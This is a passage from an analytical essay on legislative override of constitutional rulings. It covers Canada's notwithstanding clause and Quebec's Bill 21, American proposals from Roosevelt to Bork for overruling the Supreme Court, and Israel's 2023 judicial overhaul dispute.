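The textual arguments are more evenly balanced. A declaration doesn't change how a law operates, which favors Webber, but a judge who makes one still measures the law against a provision that she must disregard under section 33, at least when she decides how the law operates. Leckey also acknowledges the practical problem that if judges can choose whether to examine a protected law, people will find it harder to predict when they will. In the Bill 21 case, four judges took roughly Webber's view.

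This dispute could affect whether an override survives. Leckey cites a 2022 survey in which 64.5 percent of Quebecers thought it important for the Supreme Court to say whether Bill 21 was discriminatory. Only 46.7 percent said they would still support the law if the courts confirmed that it violated the charters of rights. The second figure is weak evidence, because people often misjudge how they would react to a hypothetical ruling. But it suggests that some voters who accept an override see a difference between setting aside a right that a law might breach and one that a court has found it to breach.

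### Overriding before any ruling

Leckey argues that recent practice doesn't fit the view that the clause is a way for legislatures to disagree with judges. The simplest reason is that most recent overrides came before a court had ruled on the law.

The breadth of the declarations is stronger evidence that an override need not express disagreement with judges about what a right means. According to the trial judge in the Bill 21 case, whom Leckey quotes, it was the first law to override sections 2 and 7 to 15 of the Canadian Charter and sections 1 to 38 of Quebec's own charter at the same time. Those sections include the right to a lawyer on arrest and the ban on cruel punishment. It is hard to believe that the National Assembly disagreed with the courts about what those rights mean for teachers' headscarves. *Ford* allows such lists because a legislature may not know which rights a challenger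 will rely on. That is a sensible reason for caution, but a legislature can't claim that judges have misread a right if it can't say which right is at stake.

A legislature can, however, predict a ruling from earlier ones. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that a Sikh pupil in Quebec could bring a ceremonial dagger to school under safety conditions, so Quebec's government had some idea how judges might treat a ban on religious symbols in classrooms. A pre-emptive override can express disagreement with such precedents. A declaration that named only religious freedom and equality would have made any such disagreement much easier to see.

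Guillaume Rousseau and François Côté defend pre-emptive use on another ground. They think it fits Quebec's civil-law tradition, in which legislators prefer to settle general rules in advance rather than leave judges to develop them case by case. This explains why the legislature might act first, but it doesn't show that the legislature has its own reading of the right.

Governments may also use the notwithstanding clause to avoid a lawsuit they think they would win, which is neither a misgiving nor a disagreement about rights. This plausibly explains a 2020 New Brunswick bill on proof of immunization. The usual counts leave it out because a legislative committee removed the override and the legislature then defeated the bill.

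After the Bill 21 ruling, Mathieu Lévesque, interim leader of the Coalition Avenir Québec, the party that passed the law, called section 33 the "parliamentary sovereignty" provision and complained that declarations would cast doubt on the defense of Quebec's collective rights (Droit-inc, *Loi 21 validée par la Cour suprême*, 2026). He was claiming that the rights of the Quebec nation should come first and that its legislature should decide when they do. His argument is closer to Blakeney's wish to put health care ahead of a listed right than to a claim that judges had misunderstood religious freedom.

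Kahana (2002), in *Understanding the Notwithstanding Mechanism*, argues that a legislature should wait for the Supreme Court to rule on its law before deciding whether to accept the Court's conclusions. The public could then compare two readings of the right. But Kahana also describes section 33 as allowing legislatures to displace most Charter rights, so even an override made after such a ruling would leave the Court's reading in place for other laws.

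### When the words survive and the protection doesn't

These distinctions matter most for a charter that its founders want to last. Such a charter needs fidelity, meaning that rulings and laws agree with what it requires, and permanence, meaning that its words and their practical effect both survive. An override can affect fidelity without affecting permanence, or permanence without affecting fidelity.

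If the court was right about the hospital law and the legislature replaces its reading, the clause keeps its wording but protects less than before, and officially nobody has breached it. Legislators could then use the same reasoning to restrict protests at courthouses, schools and government offices, and the clause might eventually protect only protests that nobody in power would notice.

Departing from the right or suspending the remedy harms the woman with the placard just as much, but the court's reading still protects other people, and the legislature has openly made an exception. The main danger is that a legislature could renew the exception forever, or make enough exceptions, to remove most of the clause's effect without changing its meaning. The three judges in the Bill 21 case who thought section 33 could not permanently impair or extinguish a right were responding to this danger.

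Suppose the court was wrong, and the clause properly understood allows reasonable limits on where people protest. If the legislature can replace the court's reading, it can restore the correct one, in the courthouse case as well as the hospital case. If it can only depart from the right, it can save the hospital law, but the mistaken reading still governs every other case. Legislators would have to make a new exception each time the mistake caused trouble, and a correct understanding of the clause would look like a series of violations. This is the practical harm of the misrepresentation Waldron complains about.

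A legislature that can replace a court's reading of a charter can correct or distort the charter's meaning, while one that can only make exceptions leaves that meaning unchanged. The choice between these powers depends on whether the legislature or the court is more likely to be wrong, and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Amending a charter's words can also restore the protection its founders intended. Suppose judges decide that a silent placard isn't "speech", so the clause no longer protects the woman holding it. An amendment protecting "peaceful speech or silent protest" would protect her again. A rule against ever changing the text would prevent that amendment and leave her unprotected.

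Anyone can check whether a charter's words have survived by comparing two copies of the text. Checking whether anyone is following them is much harder, because people who agree on the words of a right often disagree in good faith about what they require. A legislature that replaces a court's reading will call this a correction, and the judges may call it a violation. Deciding who is right requires judging the two readings on their merits, and the legislature and the court each have a stake in the answer.

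## Could Congress or American voters overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution?

The United States has no override clause, and its Constitution does not name a final interpreter, so Americans have argued since the 1790s over whether the Supreme Court's reading binds everyone else. Supporters of judicial supremacy often quote Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) that judges have the duty "to say what the law is". But many scholars read him more narrowly, according to the Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court (2021), a panel President Joe Biden appointed to study proposals for reforming the Court. They think Marshall held only that a court may refuse to apply an unconstitutional law, not that Congress and the president must accept the court's view in everything they do.

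### Three presidents who disagreed with judges

Departmentalism is the view that each branch of government may act on its own reading of the constitution. Most of its American supporters accept that officials must obey a court's order in a particular case, but deny that the court's reasoning binds anyone outside that case.

Thomas Jefferson acted on this view after he became president in 1801. The Sedition Act of 1798 had made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, and federal judges had upheld it and jailed newspaper editors. Jefferson thought the Act void and pardoned the people convicted under it. He wrote to Abigail Adams in 1804 that if judges could settle constitutional questions for the legislature and the president as well as for themselves, they would become "a despotic branch".

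In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress could create a national bank. When Congress voted to renew the bank's charter in 1832, President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, partly because he considered the bank unconstitutional. He wrote that the judges' opinion had "no more authority over Congress than the opinion of Congress has over the judges".

Neither president defied a court. A president may pardon any federal offender and veto any bill, and a ruling that Congress may create a bank does not require Congress to create one. Both men also wanted to limit the government more strictly than the judges did. Abraham Lincoln's case is harder because he wanted Congress to do something the Court had said it could not do.

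Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom because he had lived in territory where Congress had banned slavery. In 1857 the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories. Lincoln accepted that the ruling decided Scott's own case but not that it was binding on Congress, and he said he would try to get the Court to overrule it. In his 1861 inaugural address, he warned that if the Court's decisions irrevocably fixed policy on vital questions, "the people will have ceased to be their own rulers". In 1862 Congress banned slavery in the territories and Lincoln signed the law, although the ruling still stood. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery everywhere in 1865, before the Supreme Court had considered the new law.

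### The Court claims the last word

The Court made its strongest claim to supremacy in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). After *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) held that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, the governor and legislature of Arkansas tried to keep Black pupils out of a high school in Little Rock. They argued that *Brown* did not bind them because the state had not been a party to it. All nine justices signed an opinion rejecting this argument. They reasoned that the Constitution is the supreme law and that *Marbury* made the judiciary supreme in explaining what it means, so the reading of the Constitution in *Brown* was also supreme law and bound every state official.

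Arkansas's argument had much the same form as Lincoln's, so anyone who admires Lincoln's resistance to *Dred Scott* has to explain why Arkansas should not have resisted *Brown*. The natural answer, that *Dred Scott* was wrong and *Brown* was right, leaves open who should decide which rulings are wrong.

*City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) applied the same principle to Congress. In 1990 the Court had decided that the First Amendment generally does not exempt religious people from laws that apply to everyone. Congress disagreed and in 1993 passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which required governments to have a compelling reason for substantially burdening religious practice. When the Texas city of Boerne refused to let a Catholic church enlarge its building in a historic district, the archbishop sued under the Act. The Court held that Congress may enforce constitutional rights against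 the states but may not decide what those rights are, and struck the Act down as applied to states and cities.

Three years later, in *Dickerson v. United States*, the Court rejected a 1968 law that Congress had passed to undo *Miranda v. Arizona*, which requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody.

### Does law need one final interpreter?

The philosophers of law Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer defended *Cooper* when most scholars and many officials would not take it at face value. In *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997), they argued that officials should treat the Court's interpretations as having the same authority as the Constitution.

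Alexander and Schauer start from disagreement, as Waldron does in his case against judicial review, but reach the opposite conclusion. People disagree about morality and politics, and law lets them act together anyway by settling what to do. A constitution settles matters more durably than a statute because it is harder to change, but where its words are unclear, someone must decide what they mean before they can settle anything. We expect people to obey the Constitution even when they think it is morally mistaken. Alexander and Schauer argue that we should expect them to obey the Court's interpretation for the same reason, even when they think it is wrong, since much of the benefit comes from having an answer at all.

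In *Defending Judicial Supremacy* (2000), a reply to their critics, Alexander and Schauer add that obedience does not require agreement. A driver can keep to 55 miles an hour while campaigning for a higher limit. They also argue that if the Court's rulings on search warrants bound nobody outside the original case, a police officer who disliked them would have good reason to ignore them and hope that a sympathetic judge let him off.

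They concede almost all of the historical objection, and are willing to assume that the framers did not intend the Court to be supreme and even that the Constitution rejects the idea. In their view, no text can establish its own authority. To illustrate this, they wrote a constitution that named them its supreme interpreters and would take effect when they signed it and announced the signing in a law journal. They did both, but it is not the Constitution of the United States because Americans do not accept it as such. Judicial supremacy likewise depends on whether people accept it now, and they think most people do.

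Michael Paulsen, a constitutional scholar, argued in 2003 that the reasoning in *Marbury* also applies to court judgments. A court may disregard a statute that conflicts with the Constitution because the Constitution ranks above statutes. The Constitution also ranks above judgments, so a president who finds a judgment unconstitutional may disregard it. Paulsen is more consistent than Lincoln, who accepted that a judgment binds the parties to the case. But under Paulsen's view, people who win in court could not rely on the judgment if the president disagreed with it.

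The political scientist Keith Whittington replied in 2002 that critics exaggerate how much the Court settles, since its doctrines change and politicians have resolved many constitutional disputes themselves. In a 2007 book he argued that judicial supremacy is a product of politics. In his account, presidents often defend the Court's authority because they want judges to decide a divisive question or strike down laws their opponents passed.

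The legal historian Larry Kramer argued in 2004 that the founding generation expected the public to enforce the Constitution through elections, juries, petitions and protest. He would keep judicial review but wants justices to think of the public roughly as lower-court judges think of the Supreme Court, as a higher authority that can overturn them.

### Does the final interpreter have to be a court?

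Even if law needs a final interpreter, that interpreter could be a legislature. New Zealand's Parliament has the last word on prisoner voting, and the law there is clear about which prisoners may vote, although it has changed several times. Alexander and Schauer answer that a court settles questions for longer because justices serve for life, explain their decisions and usually follow precedent, while Congress has no comparable practice. They compare the Court's frequent small changes of doctrine to household current that varies between 108 and 112 volts. For most purposes, that is steadier than current that barely varies for six days and swings wildly on the seventh. They admit that nobody has done the research needed to show that Congress would be less steady.

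The comparison looks less favorable to the Court since 2022, when it overruled *Roe v. Wade* after 49 years. Alexander and Schauer would let the Court overrule a precedent that is both wrong and harmful, and they acknowledge that this makes the law less settled. But if justices may reopen a settled question because the answer does harm, it is not obvious why elected politicians should never be allowed to.

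Lincoln's refusal to treat *Dred Scott* as binding is a difficult case for Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer. They say that the Court was right to demand his obedience and that he may also have been morally right to refuse it. Emily Sherwin, the only one of their main critics who broadly accepts *Cooper v. Aaron*, objects that this makes the duty to obey just one consideration among others, which cannot provide the stability they want.

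The settlement argument works much better against departmentalism than against a formal override. The commission gives the example of a ban on burning the American flag. Suppose the Court strikes it down and Congress, disagreeing, enacts it again. Under departmentalism, the government would have to obey any order protecting a particular defendant, but it could keep prosecuting others, each of whom would have to raise the same objection from the beginning. An override clause would let Congress declare that the ban applies despite the ruling. Congress would then have the final say instead of the Court, but everyone would know which rule applied until the override ended.

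### Roosevelt and the recall of decisions

In the early twentieth century, American courts often struck down laws on working conditions for violating property rights and freedom of contract. In 1911, for example, New York's highest court struck down a law compensating injured workers. Theodore Roosevelt, who was seeking a third term as president, responded in a speech in Columbus, Ohio, in February 1912. He said that when a judge decides what the people as a whole may do, the people should have "the right to recall that decision if they think it ..." (quoted in Blackman 2014, *Why Pack the Courts When You Can Recall Constitutional Decisions*).

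Roosevelt's plan was aimed at state courts that struck down state laws. If enough voters objected to a ruling, they could petition for a referendum, and a majority could restore the law. His rival for the Republican nomination, President William Howard Taft, attacked the plan in *The Judiciary and Progress* (1912) as a danger to judicial independence. The plan was more modest than it sounded, because voters in most states could already amend their state constitution by majority vote once the legislature had proposed a change.

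An override can replace a court's reading of a right or make an exception to the right. In his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to George U. Crocker* (1912), Roosevelt said he did not care whether voters decided that the judges had misread the Constitution or decided that they wanted the law regardless of it. He thought making a specific exception was easier and safer.

Ben Lindsey, a Colorado judge, had already drafted an amendment to his state's constitution. *Letter from Ben B. Lindsey to Theodore Roosevelt* (Lindsey, 1912) describes an amendment that would have given voters the final say only when at least one state supreme court justice dissented from the ruling. Colorado adopted a broader version that November, without the dissent requirement. The public administration scholar Mordecai Lee recounts that it was the only state to adopt Roosevelt's idea, and that the provision lasted until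 1921, when the state supreme court struck it down. One of the court's reasons was that a state's voters cannot set aside a ruling based on the federal Constitution. Colorado's voters seem never to have used the provision.

### Proposals to let Congress overrule the Court

The Supreme Court struck down two federal child labor laws, in 1918 and 1922, and a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia in 1923. In 1924, Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin ran for president on the platform of the Conference for Progressive Political Action, which called for a constitutional amendment letting Congress make a law effective "over a judicial veto" by enacting it again. The platform (reproduced by the American Presidency Project) compared this to Congress's power to override a president's veto. But a veto override takes two-thirds of each house, and La Follette wanted Congress to be able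 to overrule the Court by ordinary statute.

Charles Evans Hughes, a former justice who later became chief justice, said the plan would put Americans "at the mercy of a congressional majority", according to JFK+50's *State Secretary Says Election of Third Party Ticket Would Be Progress* (2024). An editorial reproduced in Utah Digital Newspapers' *What's a Constitution For?* complained that Congress could make an unconstitutional measure constitutional merely by repeating it.

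La Follette won 17 percent of the vote and carried only Wisconsin. Afterwards an Iowa congressman asked the Library of Congress how often the Court had struck down federal laws. The answer, Time reported, was 49 out of roughly 50,000. The Court rarely used its power, but the count doesn't show that the power was unimportant, because it gives a child labor law the same weight as any minor act. The platform's amendment covered only acts of Congress, so it would not have applied to the 405 state laws the Court had also struck down by 1922.

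In 1937 La Follette's former running mate, Senator Burton Wheeler, introduced a more cautious amendment with Senator Homer Bone. It would have let Congress reverse a ruling against one of its laws by a two-thirds vote of each house, but only after the next election. Wheeler supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which the Court had been dismantling, but opposed the president's plan to add justices. The commission notes that two of Roosevelt's closest advisers reportedly preferred an override too. In their version, Congress could override a ruling immediately by a two-thirds vote or after an election by a simple majority.

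Conservatives then took up the idea. Robert Bork, a judge whose Supreme Court nomination the Senate had rejected in 1987, argued in 1996 that judges were taking the most important moral and cultural decisions away from voters. He proposed an amendment letting simple majorities of the House and Senate change or reverse the Court's rulings.

Tushnet went further in 2005, proposing an amendment that would have barred courts from reviewing the constitutionality of federal or state statutes unless Congress authorized them to. Congress could, for instance, have kept judicial review of state laws while ending it for its own. The amendment would have changed the default for judicial review more than it would have created a power to override court rulings.

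In 2021, the law professors Ryan Doerfler and Samuel Moyn distinguished reforms that change who sits on the Court from reforms that take power away from it. They preferred the second kind and discussed a legislative override as one option. They did not work out its details, and the commission observed that no recent supporter of overrides had.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Vote required | Would it need an Article V amendment? |
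|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore Roosevelt, 1912 | A state court strikes down a state law, and voters petition | Majority in a state referendum | No for rulings on a state constitution, yes for rulings on the federal one |
| La Follette, 1924 | The Supreme Court strikes down a federal law | An ordinary act of Congress | Yes |
| Wheeler and Bone, 1937 | The Supreme Court strikes down a federal law, and an election follows | Two-thirds of each house | Yes |
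| Bork, 1996 | A Supreme Court decision | Simple majority of each house | Yes |
| Tushnet, 2005 | None, because courts cannot review laws without permission | An ordinary act of Congress to permit review | Yes |
| Doerfler and Moyn, 2021 | Not specified | Not specified | Very probably |

### The 2021 commission's assessment

The presidential commission on the Supreme Court thought it highly likely that the Court would strike down an ordinary statute creating a system of overrides, because the justices would see it as a way around Article V, which governs constitutional amendments. An amendment would avoid this problem. The commission's 36 members voted unanimously to submit their report, according to the Bolch Judicial Institute's *Levi, Lemos, Dellinger Conclude Service on Presidential Supreme Court Commission* (2021). They did not recommend an override or anything else, so their analysis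 is best read as a list of arguments.

They expected an override to move power to elected politicians and to involve more people in arguing about the Constitution. They were less sure that Congress would use it, since the national legislatures of Canada and Israel rarely had. Still, the possibility of an override might make judges more deferential. The Canadian evidence is now out of date, because provinces have since used the notwithstanding clause much more often. A note in the report also wrongly says that Canada's Supreme Court invalidated Quebec's blanket override in *Ford*.

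The commission also noticed a flaw in proposals that cover only Supreme Court decisions. The justices choose most of their cases, so they could decline to review a lower court ruling that struck down a federal law. Congress could not override that ruling, though it could have if the Supreme Court had made it. An override clause would therefore have to cover lower courts as well.

Critics of legislative override worry most about its effect on minorities. Supporters answer that the Court has rarely protected people without political power, and that countries like New Zealand and Australia protect rights about as well without judicial supremacy. The commission was cautious about such comparisons because these countries have different systems of government and stronger commitments to social benefits. Europeans can also take rights claims to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

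Congress might still weaken judicial supremacy without an amendment. Paulsen suggested in 2000 that it could pass a statute telling courts not to treat earlier abortion rulings as binding precedents. Others think only judges can decide how much weight a precedent has. Nearly everyone agrees that Congress cannot cancel a court's order for the parties in a finished case.

### The birthright citizenship ruling

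The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people born in the United States and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to deny citizenship to many children whose parents were in the country illegally or temporarily. On 30 June 2026, in *Trump v. Barbara*, the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects these children and struck the order down. Trump asked Congress that day to pass a law ending birthright citizenship.

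Several Republicans have tried to replace the Court's reading of the Constitution with Congress's own by statute, an approach the Court rejected in *Boerne*. Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill to write Trump's order into law. A House bill, the Birthright Citizenship Act, would count newborns as subject to American jurisdiction only if at least one parent was a citizen, a national or a lawful permanent resident (PJ Media, *Trump, Congressional GOP Propose a Workaround to Save Citizenship Despite SCOTUS*, 2026). *No, Congress Can't Just Overrule the Supreme Court on Birthright Citizenship* (Root, 2026) compares Banks's bill to a Democratic Congress banning handguns in Washington after the Court had struck down such a ban in 2008. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, also concluded that only a constitutional amendment would work.

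Senator Eric Schmitt thought that Justice Brett Kavanaugh "MAY have left Congress a door", according to Townhall's *Sen. Eric Schmitt Declares War on Birthright Citizenship* (2026). This seems unlikely to help him, because five other justices formed a majority without Kavanaugh. Schmitt evidently saw the risk, as he also promised a constitutional amendment. A new statute could still lead to a new lawsuit and give the Court a chance to change its mind. That was Lincoln's strategy, and PJ Media quotes him on *Dred Scott* to support it.

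Some on the left quote Lincoln too. In 2026 the Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act again in *Callais*, and House Democrats discussed reforms at a hearing in May. Talking Points Memo's *Democrats Flirt with Radical Reforms Needed to Dethrone Supreme Court* describes the boldest version of an idea popular with some scholars and activists, in which Congress would bar the Court from striking down new federal laws, and Congress and the president would ignore any ruling that did so anyway. Nikolas Bowie, a Harvard law professor, told the hearing that voters had not chosen justices to override Congress's interpretation of the Constitution. In The New York Times' *Congress Must Assert Its Power Over the Supreme Court* (2024), he and Daphna Renan had argued that Congress should write into law a presumption that its statutes are constitutional.

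Congress could ignore the Court without an amendment, but it would need a president willing to go along, and it would give the next president a precedent for ignoring rulings that protect Congress. La Follette's proposed amendment was safer in this respect because it would have written the override power and its limits into the Constitution.

Most current proposals would keep judicial supremacy but add justices, limit their terms to 18 years or enforce ethics rules. Florence and Newland (2026), in *Congress Must Rein In the Anti-Democratic Roberts Court Enabling Trump's Power Grabs*, would require six or seven justices to agree before striking down a federal law. They would also consider a short deadline for constitutional challenges, so that the Congress that passed a law could respond quickly if the Court struck it down. None of these proposals would amend the Constitution to let Congress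 re-enact a law that the Court has struck down.

### Why the country has not adopted an override

The main obstacle is that the Constitution is hard to amend, since thirteen states can block a change. In September 2026, a Republican proposal to fix the number of justices at nine failed even though it would have had no immediate effect. CBS News' *House rejects GOP constitutional amendment to limit Supreme Court to 9 justices* (2026) reports that it fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

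A coalition large enough to amend the Constitution also has little need for an override, because it can reverse the ruling by amendment. The Sixteenth Amendment allowed a federal income tax after the Court had struck one down in 1895. In 1970 the Court held that Congress could not lower the voting age for state elections, and the Twenty-Sixth Amendment lowered it to 18 the next year. An override would be most useful to a majority that is too small to amend the Constitution, and therefore too small to adopt the override.

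Each side has also tended to want an override only while the Court was ruling against it. Appointing new justices has been easier, and a side that is losing but expects to control the Court one day has a reason not to weaken it. The Court began upholding New Deal laws in 1937, which removed most of the reason for Wheeler's amendment. Bork's allies eventually got the abortion ruling they wanted from Republican-appointed justices.

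Congress also often fails to use the powers it has. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Court struck down the formula that decided which states and counties needed federal approval to change their voting rules. Congress could write a new formula without overriding the Court, but Democrats have never found enough Republican support to pass one. Casey Burgat, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Roll Call (*In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court*, 2026) that small majorities and polarization make it hard to use powers that "exist on paper". La Follette's version of an override would face the same difficulty today, because it would require an ordinary act of Congress, and most bills now need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster.

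### What Congress can already change by statute

If the Court has only interpreted a statute, Congress can amend the statute. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at an Alabama tire factory, discovered late in her career that the company had paid her less than men in the same job. In 2007 the Court held, five to four, that she had complained too late because the deadline ran from the company's original decisions about her pay. In 2009 Congress passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, under which each unequal paycheck starts a new filing period. The Act did not revive Ledbetter's own case, which had already ended in a final judgment.

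Roll Call describes this as the last time Congress directly responded to a Supreme Court ruling with a law. That seems too strong, since the First Step Act of 2018 changed a harsh sentencing rule for gun crimes that the Court had adopted in 1993. But such laws have become less common. Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge counted about 275 overrides of statutory rulings between 1967 and 2011, with a sharp decline after 1998. Since 2010, the Court has narrowed what inventors can patent, and bipartisan groups in Congress have repeatedly failed to pass a bill in response.

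Congress can often give people more protection by law than the Court finds in the Constitution, but it cannot permit what the Court finds the Constitution forbids. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act, for example, no longer binds states, but it still binds the federal government because Congress may restrain federal officials.

Courts still interpret even a successful statute. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Court held that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act protected a chain of craft stores whose owners objected on religious grounds to paying for some contraceptives in their employees' health insurance. Some legislators who voted for the Act in 1993 had told the justices that they never meant it to reach that far.

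## What did Israel's dispute over an override clause show?

Overriding the United States Supreme Court would require a constitutional amendment that no likely majority could pass. In Israel, a simple majority of the parliament, the Knesset, can change most of the constitution. But in January 2023, when a government with 64 of the 120 seats proposed letting 61 members overrule Israel's Supreme Court, the proposal set off some of the largest protests in the country's history. The prime minister abandoned the override within six months.

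### A constitution in chapters

Israel has no single constitutional document. The first Knesset could not agree on one, so in 1950 it decided to write the constitution in separate chapters, called Basic Laws. The Knesset can amend a Basic Law by a majority of the members voting, however few take part, unless the law itself requires more. For example, Section 4 of the Basic Law on the Knesset, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Basic Laws of Israel* (1958), guarantees equal elections and can be changed only by a majority of all members, or 61 votes.

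Section 4 led to the first ruling against an Israeli statute. In *Bergman v Minister of Finance* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the state could not fund only the parties already in the Knesset, because this made elections unequal and the law had not received 61 votes. The Knesset could treat new parties fairly or pass the law again with 61 votes, and it chose to fund new parties too. Israel therefore had a narrow kind of weak-form review before Canada adopted its Charter.

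In 1992 the Knesset passed two Basic Laws on rights. The law protecting human dignity and liberty passed by 32 votes to 21, and the law protecting freedom of occupation, the right to pursue any trade or profession, passed by 23 votes to none. In *United Mizrahi Bank v Migdal* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld a law on farmers' debts, but most of the judges reasoned that Basic Laws rank above ordinary statutes and that courts may strike down statutes that conflict with them. By 2023 the Court had struck down about twenty laws or parts of laws.

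### The override Israel already has

The original law on freedom of occupation, reproduced as *Basic Law* (1992), had no override. The Knesset added one because of a dispute over meat imports. The government had controlled imports of frozen meat and bought only kosher meat. When it opened the trade to private companies, one company, Mitrael, wanted to import non-kosher meat. In 1993 the Court held that the government could not refuse on religious grounds without clear authority in a statute. Orthodox parties objected, and Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin wanted their support.

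In 1994 the Knesset replaced the Basic Law on freedom of occupation with a new version that included an override modeled on Canada's. Under section 8, a law that violates freedom of occupation is valid if a majority of all Knesset members pass it and it "explicitly states that it is valid" (in the Knesset's translation) despite the Basic Law. Such a law expires after four years. The Knesset then used section 8 to ban imports of non-kosher meat.

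The ban was due to lapse in 1998, but that year the Knesset amended the Basic Law so that the expiry rule did not apply to laws passed within a year of the new version taking effect, which included the meat law. No other law has used the override clause, so Israel's only override became permanent before it could expire. The Knesset could do this because removing the time limit took no more votes than using the override.

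### The package of January 2023

Benjamin Netanyahu returned to power in December 2022 at the head of a coalition of right-wing and religious parties. Six days later his justice minister, Yariv Levin, announced a plan with several parts. For each part, the table gives the rule at the time, Levin's proposal and the outcome.

| Subject | Rule in January 2023 | Levin's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
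| Override | Only for freedom of occupation | 61 members could restore a law the Court had struck down. After a unanimous ruling, they would have to wait for the next Knesset. | Netanyahu dropped it in June 2023 |
| Striking down a law | A majority of the judges hearing the case | All 15 judges would sit, and 12 would have to agree | It did not become law |
| Review of Basic Laws | Unsettled | Courts would have no power to review them | The Court claimed the power in 2024 |
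| Choosing judges | A committee on which politicians held four of nine seats | The governing coalition would have a majority on the committee | A different change passed in 2025 |
| Reasonableness | Courts could set aside extremely unreasonable government decisions | Courts would lose this ground of review | A narrower ban passed in 2023, and the Court struck it down |
| Legal advice | The attorney general's opinions bound ministers | Ministers could reject the advice | A version passed in 2026 |

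The reasonableness standard applies to officials' decisions rather than statutes. Two weeks after Levin's announcement, the Court relied on it, among other grounds, to order Netanyahu to dismiss from the cabinet Aryeh Deri, a party leader recently convicted of tax offences.

### Why 61 votes?

An Israeli government needs the confidence of the Knesset, so its coalition usually has at least 61 seats. Members are elected on national party lists, which makes it risky for them to defy their leaders. A 61-vote threshold therefore requires a coalition's own members to turn up and vote but, unlike Finland's five-sixths rule, does not require any opposition votes.

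The override bill passed its first reading, the first of three main votes, on 14 March 2023 by 61 votes to 52. It would have let the Knesset protect a law before any ruling or restore one after a court struck it down. The 61 votes in favour were the minimum the bill would have required for an override. Hundreds of thousands of people were protesting against the bill at the time.

A coalition with only 61 seats, or without a majority, would find the threshold harder to meet, since one absent or rebellious member could block an override. But such a coalition would probably also struggle to pass the controversial laws that lead to rulings.

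### The case for the reform

Supporters' best argument is that the Court's power to strike down statutes had a weak basis. Fewer than half of the Knesset's members voted for either of the 1992 laws, voters never approved them in a referendum, and the law on human dignity does not mention striking down statutes. Three years later, judges used these laws to claim a power over legislation that Britain and New Zealand have never given their courts. Supporters could also say that an override was not unusual, since Canada had one and Israel had copied it in 1994.

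They also objected to how Israel chose its judges. Three of the selection committee's nine members were Supreme Court judges, and appointing someone to that court took seven votes, so the three could together block any candidate. Simcha Rothman, who steered the reform through the Knesset's constitution committee, still makes this argument. "It is inconceivable that judges should have a veto over who joins them," he said in a debate reported in *Knesset moves to dismantle Netanyahu government's judicial reforms* (Rosenberg, 2026).

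The argument about judges' influence over appointments seems stronger than the one about the origin of judicial review. The Knesset wrote the 1994 override before the *Mizrahi* ruling, and the override would have had little point unless courts could otherwise refuse to apply laws that conflicted with the Basic Law. A former internal security minister makes a related point in ynet's *עכשיו הזמן ל"חוק יסוד*. In 2009 the Court struck down his law allowing a private prison, after a company had finished building it. He still accepts the Court's power, because the Knesset has had 34 years to repeal the laws it rests on and has not done so. His argument is fair on freedom of occupation but weaker on human dignity, because the Knesset can leave a right in place without approving everything judges have drawn from it.

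### The case against it

Opponents' best argument is that Israel has almost nothing apart from its courts to restrain a majority. It has a single legislative chamber, which the government normally controls, no states or provinces, and no president with a veto. Its citizens also can't take their government to a court like the European Court of Human Rights. A Canadian government that overrides the Charter still can't easily amend the constitution, and it can't override the right to vote. Levin's draft exempted no rights from override.

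The parts of the package would also have reinforced each other. The coalition would have chosen the judges, and 12 of them would have had to agree to strike down a law. Even then, 61 Knesset members could have restored it. The coalition could have put any provision it feared losing into a Basic Law, which no court could have reviewed. An override is meant to let politicians respond to an independent court, but here the coalition would have controlled who sat on the court, so comparisons with Canada were misleading even where the clauses looked alike.

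Israel also tests Waldron's argument for legislatures, which assumes a society generally committed to minority rights. Arab citizens make up about a fifth of the population, and parties that rely on their votes have seldom been part of a government. Opponents of the override clause did not trust a bare majority to be committed to minority rights. Supporters doubted that the judges represented the country, and a lawyer for the Knesset later told the Court that people criticized it for lacking ideological diversity.

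### Protest, retreat and a ruling

Protesters gathered every week from January 2023, and thousands of military reservists threatened to stop volunteering for duty. On 25 March the defense minister, Yoav Gallant, called for a halt to the legislation, saying the dispute was harming the army. Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing Gallant, crowds protested overnight, and unions called a general strike. On 27 March Netanyahu suspended the legislation for talks with the opposition. In June he told the Wall Street Journal that he had dropped the idea of an override by simple majority.

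The coalition then made a smaller change. On 24 July it amended the Basic Law on the judiciary to stop courts from reviewing decisions by the government or its ministers for reasonableness. The vote was 64 to 0 because the opposition walked out. All 15 Supreme Court judges heard the challenges in September, the first time the full bench had sat together. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and the government shelved the rest of its plan.

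The Court struck the amendment down on 1 January 2024 by eight votes to seven. Twelve judges agreed that the Court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, where the Knesset had exceeded its power to write a constitution, though four of them would not have used that power here. Two of the eight had already retired and by law had only three months to finish their cases, so a judgment two weeks later would probably have gone the other way.

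The reform was meant to give the Knesset the last word, and instead led the Court to claim the power to review the constitution itself. There is a good argument for that power, because if a simple majority can pass a Basic Law and no court can review it, a coalition can protect any statute by labeling it a Basic Law. But judges now decide the limits of their own authority, and a Knesset that disagrees has no clear lawful way to respond. By Tushnet's definition, review in Israel was close to weak-form, because the constitution was so easy to amend, until the ruling made it strong-form on the most basic questions.

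### Changing the judges instead

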